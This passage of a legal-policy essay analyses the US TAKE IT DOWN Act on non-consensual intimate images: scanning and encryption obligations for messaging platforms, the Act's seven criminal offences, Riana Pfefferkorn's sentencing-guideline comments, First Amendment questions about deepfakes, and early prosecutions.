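A stronger version of this reply is that a scan may not count as a search if it reveals only whether a file is contraband, because nobody has a protected privacy interest in contraband. Pfefferkorn discussed this "binary search" theory in her 2022 post and found that it hadn't caught on in CSAM cases. The theory suits NCII even less, because a nude picture of an adult may be lawful in the private files of the woman it shows, or of a partner she sent it to, so a match there wouldn't reveal a crime.

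The government may be able to defend the Act most easily by reading "known" to cover only copies that a platform has already noticed. The Act then wouldn't compel a search, and little constitutional doubt would remain. Courts often prefer readings that avoid constitutional problems. The FTC has made this reading harder to defend by telling companies that they must find duplicates. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) went further and told clients that the Act will require platforms to monitor content.

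### Pfefferkorn's record on encryption

Private messages raise a practical problem as well as a constitutional one. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company can't see whether it contains a reported picture.

Pfefferkorn has written about encryption for years, but very little of that work concerns this Act. Her clearest statement on the Act and encryption is an open letter she signed to the leaders of the House committee handling the bill, the Internet Society's *Fix the TAKE IT DOWN Act to Protect Encryption* (2025). She and 12 other individual experts signed it, along with 20 organisations, on 4 April 2025, between the Senate and House votes. The signatories called the bill "an existential threat to encryption" and asked Congress to extend the exception for email to private messaging, private storage and other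 encrypted services, but Congress did not make the change.

Her Techdirt posts on encryption are about other proposals. In 2023 she criticized the STOP CSAM Act, a bill that would have let victims sue online services for negligently facilitating child exploitation, because plaintiffs could have argued that providing encryption was itself negligent. When senators revived the bill in 2025, she wrote that no politician should discourage encryption after Salt Typhoon, a major hack of US telecommunications companies. She mentioned the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the same post, but didn't apply this argument to it. In her May 2026 article, she doesn't discuss encryption and describes covered platforms generally as "public-facing". That may be shorthand for the statute's phrase "serves the public", or it may mean that she now thinks private messaging is less exposed than the letter suggested. The Internet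 Society and EFF make the detailed case that the Act threatens encryption.

### Does the Act reach private messages?

The statute's definition of a covered platform lists "messages" as a kind of user content and exempts email but no other private communication. ZwillGen notes that the statute has no exception for end-to-end encrypted platforms. The FTC lists messaging among the covered services, and IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* also says messaging platforms are likely included. The National Law Review says the definition may also cover cloud computing.

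A messaging company could argue that the Act covers only services that mainly provide a "forum", and that a conversation between two people isn't one. The exemption for email weakens this argument, because Congress wouldn't have needed it if the definition already excluded private correspondence. Cloud storage providers have a stronger argument that the Act doesn't cover them, at least when people use their services only to back up their own files.

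Even if a messaging service is a covered platform, the removal duty may not cover a particular message, because it applies only to pictures that someone has "published", a word the Act doesn't define. The Congressional Research Service, discussing the criminal offences, suggests that a court could find that sending a picture to one other person isn't publishing it. It also cites a federal court decision, upheld on appeal on other grounds, that treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing under a different section of the same communications statute. The most natural reading is that a picture sent to one friend isn't published, but one sent to a chat with hundreds of members probably is.

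### What an encrypted service could do

Suppose a man posts a nude picture of his ex-girlfriend in an encrypted group chat with 200 members, and one of them tells her. She sends the company a removal request.

The company could refuse, arguing that it can't find the picture. Under the Act, a valid request must contain enough information for the platform to locate the image, and a description is little use to a company that can't read the chat. Refusing keeps everyone's messages private, but it doesn't help the woman, and the FTC might not accept the company's argument.

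It could rely on user reports instead. If the member who told her reports the message, the app can send the company a readable copy without weakening anyone else's encryption. The company can then ban the man or close the group. It could also design the app to delete the message from members' phones. In a survey of online services that Pfefferkorn published in 2022, the companies rated user reports as more useful than any other technique against most of the 12 kinds of abuse she asked about.

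The exception was CSAM, for which companies found scanning more useful. Finding copies of a known intimate image is a similar task, so the survey may overstate how well user reports would work for NCII. User reports also require someone in the chat to be willing to report the image, and they won't reveal copies in other chats. A bystander's report isn't a valid removal request unless the woman has authorised it, so the app would have to link it to her own request.

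Scanning on the device would find more. The app would compute a hash of each picture before encrypting it and check that hash against a list of reported images. Apple announced a tool called NeuralHash to check photos for CSAM before they were uploaded to iCloud, then abandoned it. Such scanning leaves the encryption formally intact, but the software still inspects every private picture people send. Pfefferkorn's Fourth Amendment argument would be strongest if the Act compelled this scanning. She made a similar argument in August 2024 against a lawsuit that sought to force Apple to scan iCloud, warning that a court order would turn Apple into a government agent.

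Finally, the company could drop end-to-end encryption and search everything on its servers. This would make copies easiest to find but would expose every user's messages to hackers and to the company. EFF points out that victims of NCII often depend on encryption to talk to advocates, store evidence or escape an abuser.

For most services, relying on user reports is the sensible choice, and the Act seems to allow it. It requires "reasonable efforts" and punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply", and it would be odd to call a company unreasonable for failing to search messages it can't read. "Existential threat" is therefore too strong a description of the statute. But the signatories of the Internet Society letter had a more modest point that still stands, which is that a nervous company might weaken its encryption to be safe because nobody has defined reasonable efforts.

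Supporters of the Act have concentrated on free speech. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defended the bill against First Amendment objections, arguing that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. That argument doesn't help a messaging company decide how to handle a removal request.

The FTC hasn't done much to resolve this uncertainty either. Its business guide says that intimate content may appear in messages and recommends hashing, but doesn't mention encryption. Neither does the FTC chairman's letter, although one recipient, Meta, owns WhatsApp, which encrypts messages end to end by default. The agency could remove most of the uncertainty by stating that an encrypted service complies if it acts on user reports, even if it doesn't search anything else.

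## What the criminal offences cover and why Pfefferkorn urged delay on sentencing

Pfefferkorn commented on the Act's criminal offences mainly in a letter of 28 January 2026 to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines federal judges must consult but don't have to follow. The Commission had proposed where to place the new offences in those guidelines. Writing in a personal capacity, Pfefferkorn asked it to wait until courts had handled enough cases to learn from.

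### Seven offences

Pfefferkorn counts seven offences in the Act. They differ by whether a person publishes an image or threatens to, whether the image is real or a digital forgery, and whether it depicts an adult or a minor. These distinctions would produce eight offences, but Congress covered threats to publish real images of adults and of minors in a single provision.

| Offence | What prosecutors must also prove |
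|---|---|
| Publishing a real image of an adult | The defendant knew or should have known that the person expected privacy, and the publication caused harm or the defendant meant it to |
| Publishing a forgery of an adult | The person didn't consent, and the publication caused harm or the defendant meant it to |
| Publishing a real image of a minor | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
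| Publishing a forgery of a minor | The same intent |
| Threatening to publish a real image of an adult or a minor | A purpose of intimidation, coercion, extortion or causing mental distress |
| Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult | The same purpose |
| Threatening to publish a forgery of a minor | The same purpose |

The harm to an adult can be psychological, financial or reputational. The two offences for publishing images of adults also exclude anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and any matter of public concern.

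Oddly, these differences mean the Act protects adults better than children in one respect. Suppose a college student posts a realistic fake nude of a friend as a joke, causing the friend real distress. If the friend is 18, that distress can satisfy the harm requirement even if the student meant no harm. But if the friend is 17, prosecutors have to prove an intent to humiliate or something similar. Other federal laws on sexual images of children may fill this gap.

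### Where the offences belong in the guidelines

The guidelines assign most federal crimes to a section that sets a starting level and raises it for aggravating facts. In December 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025) proposed assigning all seven offences to the section on threatening or harassing communications, because similar offences in the same part of the communications statute are already assigned there. The Commission asked the public whether the section on blackmail or the one on obscene material would suit some or all of the offences better.

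The choice of section affects the sentence. The harassment section normally starts at level 12, which means 10 to 16 months for a first offender. The blackmail section starts at level 9, or 4 to 10 months, but the level rises with the amount of money demanded.

Pfefferkorn thought some of the offences might belong under harassment and others under blackmail, and that the Commission should wait to see real cases before deciding. Blackmail suits a threat made to extort money, but it fits less well when someone threatens a teenager to get more nude pictures, because no money is demanded.

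### The argument for waiting

Pfefferkorn's practical reason for delay was that the offences cover such different behaviour that nobody could yet describe a typical case. Some defendants might be cyberbullies and others adults who trade pictures of a child without the child's knowledge. She wanted the Commission to study actual prosecutions "instead of writing on a blank slate".

But judges have to sentence people in the meantime. When a felony has no guideline of its own, the judge applies the most similar one, so one judge might treat a case as harassment and another might treat the same conduct as blackmail. The guidelines exist largely to prevent such inconsistency. Still, the Commission would learn from the early sentences which comparisons judges found useful, and the proposal was partly a guess about that.

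Pfefferkorn was one of many commenters. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Comment on Proposed 2026 Amendments* lists submissions from the Justice Department, federal public defenders, the advocacy group MyOwn Image, and the Joyful Heart Foundation with the law firm C.A. Goldberg. The proposals also covered drugs, fraud and several other subjects.

Pfefferkorn's constitutional reason for delay is that guidelines written now might recommend longer sentences for speech that courts later find protected. That could happen, but the damage would be limited, because if the First Amendment protects what a defendant published, the conviction is invalid and no guideline can justify a sentence. An early guideline would mainly hurt people sentenced before the ruling, especially those who had given up their right to appeal in a plea deal.

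Pfefferkorn also concedes that First Amendment challenges to similar state laws have failed, in cases such as Nebraska's *State v. Zitterkopf* (2024). This weakens the case for delay, since a federal court that found those decisions persuasive would probably uphold most of the Act's offences too.

But the state cases mostly concerned real images, which cause harm by exposing something private. A fake exposes nothing private, so the government would need a somewhat different justification for punishing it, closer to the one for defamation. Courts therefore have the most left to decide about the forgery offences.

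### A nude caricature of a politician

Pfefferkorn gives a nude deepfake of a politician as an example of speech that might be protected. She thinks such deepfakes of female politicians are better understood as misogynistic attempts to harass women out of power than as criticism of their policies. But she argues that even harmful speech about a politician can be protected, and that defendants may challenge the public-concern exception as too weak to protect it.

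Pfefferkorn, citing Jess Miers on Techdirt, notes that the Act has no express exemption for parody. She adds that even an animated cartoon might break the law if it mocked a politician with a deepfaked nude caricature.

The Act's definition of a digital forgery partly addresses this worry. A forgery must pass for a real picture when viewed as a whole, so the definition excludes ordinary drawn cartoons. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a television preacher that nobody could reasonably have taken as fact, and the definition excludes most parody of that kind too. The Act could still reach satire realistic enough to fool people, such as a photorealistic sequence inside a cartoon, though even then the rest of the cartoon might show viewers that the sequence is fake.

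A satirist who made a convincing fake would have to rely on the exception for matters of public concern. Prosecutors must show that "what is depicted is not a matter of public concern". They could argue that the picture depicts a naked body, which is a private matter. The defence could answer that it depicts a president whose vanity the artist is mocking. The literal wording favours prosecutors, because it refers to what the picture shows rather than why it was published. The harm requirement wouldn't protect the satirist much either, because good satire usually does some damage to reputation, which counts as harm.

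Pfefferkorn also cites *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had sent a woman hundreds of Facebook messages that frightened her. The decision supports her less than she suggests, because the Court held that the state had to prove the man was at least reckless about whether the messages would seem threatening, not that the messages were protected. That might help someone who published a forgery and caused harm without meaning to, since the defence could argue that the Constitution requires a more culpable state of mind than the Act does.

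### Images of children

Pfefferkorn considers the offences involving minors much safer from a First Amendment challenge. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect sexually explicit images produced using real children. Deepfakes are a harder case because they can be made without abusing a child.

The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on "morphed" images, which turn an innocent photograph of an identifiable child into a sexual one, but Pfefferkorn notes that several federal appeals courts have denied them First Amendment protection. In one of these cases, *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), a man had put girls' faces on the bodies of adult women. The court reasoned that the pictures harmed real, recognisable children even though the bodies weren't theirs.

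This protection has a gap because the rulings concern sexually explicit images, while the Act also covers plain nudity. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court said that depictions of mere nudity are protected expression. A fake nude image of a child that is not sexually explicit might therefore fall outside *Ferber*. To defend a conviction, the government would have to rely more on the Act's requirement that the defendant meant to humiliate the child or to arouse someone.

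The Act's intent requirement also matters when a student makes a fake nude of a classmate. Pfefferkorn's research with Grossman and Liu found that some students see this as a funny prank, and that some may be too young to understand how much it hurts the victim. She argues that these students may lack the required intent. But the prank is often meant to embarrass the victim, and a jury could then easily find an intent to humiliate. Her argument is stronger for a child who doesn't understand the harm the picture will do. She acknowledges that federal prosecutors generally don't charge minors, but an adult defendant could raise the same question.

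Sextortion, at the other extreme, is the use of intimate images, real or fake, to force a victim to hand over money or do something harmful. Pfefferkorn cites reporting that links dozens of teenage suicides to it. Her examples of past prosecutions include an Illinois man who received 75 years for crimes including extortion, cyberstalking and child pornography offences. A charge with a three-year maximum adds little to a sentence that long.

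Pfefferkorn therefore thought that, in cases involving threats, prosecutors might either add charges under the Act to heavier charges in the worst cases or save them for milder conduct that deserves a lower maximum sentence. Her request for more data makes the most sense here, because a sentencing guideline designed for one use could be badly wrong for the other.

### The Commission's decision

The U.S. Sentencing Commission left the Act out of its 2026 amendments. The proposal on the Act was one of five parts of a "miscellaneous" amendment, and the commissioners adopted only two of them on 16 April, according to the transcript of the Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026). Resch, in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, says the two parts added references for laws on Americans' personal data and on foreign extortion.

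Pfefferkorn got the delay she wanted, but nobody at the meeting explained why the Commission dropped the part on the Act. It also dropped the parts on fentanyl sanctions and securities fraud, so it may just have been shortening the list. The timing fits her argument better, since the first conviction under the Act had come only nine days earlier.

The delay could last a while, because the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* doesn't list the Act among its subjects for the cycle ending in May 2027. But it includes a general item on responding to legislation and case law, which would allow the Commission to return to the offences.

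### Prosecutions so far

In a footnote to her letter, Pfefferkorn predicted that the Justice Department might try to avoid losing a constitutional challenge by favouring cases with minor victims, charging only the most egregious offences against adults, or both.

James Strahler's conviction in April 2026, the first under the Act, fits that prediction well. Investigators found hundreds of additional images and videos containing morphed CSAM on his phone, according to Daily Citizen's *Feds Convict First Person for Crimes Under 'Take It Down' Act*. In September, Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that Strahler had received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims.

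Fifteen years is five times the Act's highest maximum for a single offence, so the sentence must rest on several counts, other laws, or both. The case looks like the first of Pfefferkorn's two possibilities, in which prosecutors use the Act as part of a larger case. It also suggests that judges can still impose long sentences on serious offenders without a dedicated guideline.

The government has also acted where the victims were adults. In June 2026 it seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). NCOSE names CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com as the first domains seized under the Act. In October the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of two sites used to spread CSAM and intimate images (*International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*,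 2026).

Seizing a domain is different from prosecuting a person, but the choice of targets fits the second half of her prediction, since a site that exists to publish fake nudes is a much easier target than a satirist who publishes one picture.

Her prediction is also rather hard to disprove, because it covers any case involving a child and any sufficiently bad case involving an adult. Only a run of prosecutions over mild or political images of adults would clearly contradict it. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a "flurry of prosecutions" by July and cited another report that the cases raised serious questions, but these descriptions are too vague to show that such a run has begun.

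If Pfefferkorn is right about prosecutors, waiting for the courts, as she advises, may not settle how far the Act can reach into political satire. Strahler's case, which involved threats of violence and morphed images of children, is a poor test of that question. If prosecutors keep choosing cases like it, the Commission will learn plenty about sentencing for serious abuse, but judges may seldom have to rule on a nude caricature. Pfefferkorn notes that these choices would affect how the case law develops and asks the Commission to take that into account, but she doesn't say how long it should wait for a ruling that prosecutors have good reason to avoid. The Commission could avoid this problem by writing guidelines for the offences against minors first and leaving the adult forgery offences until later.
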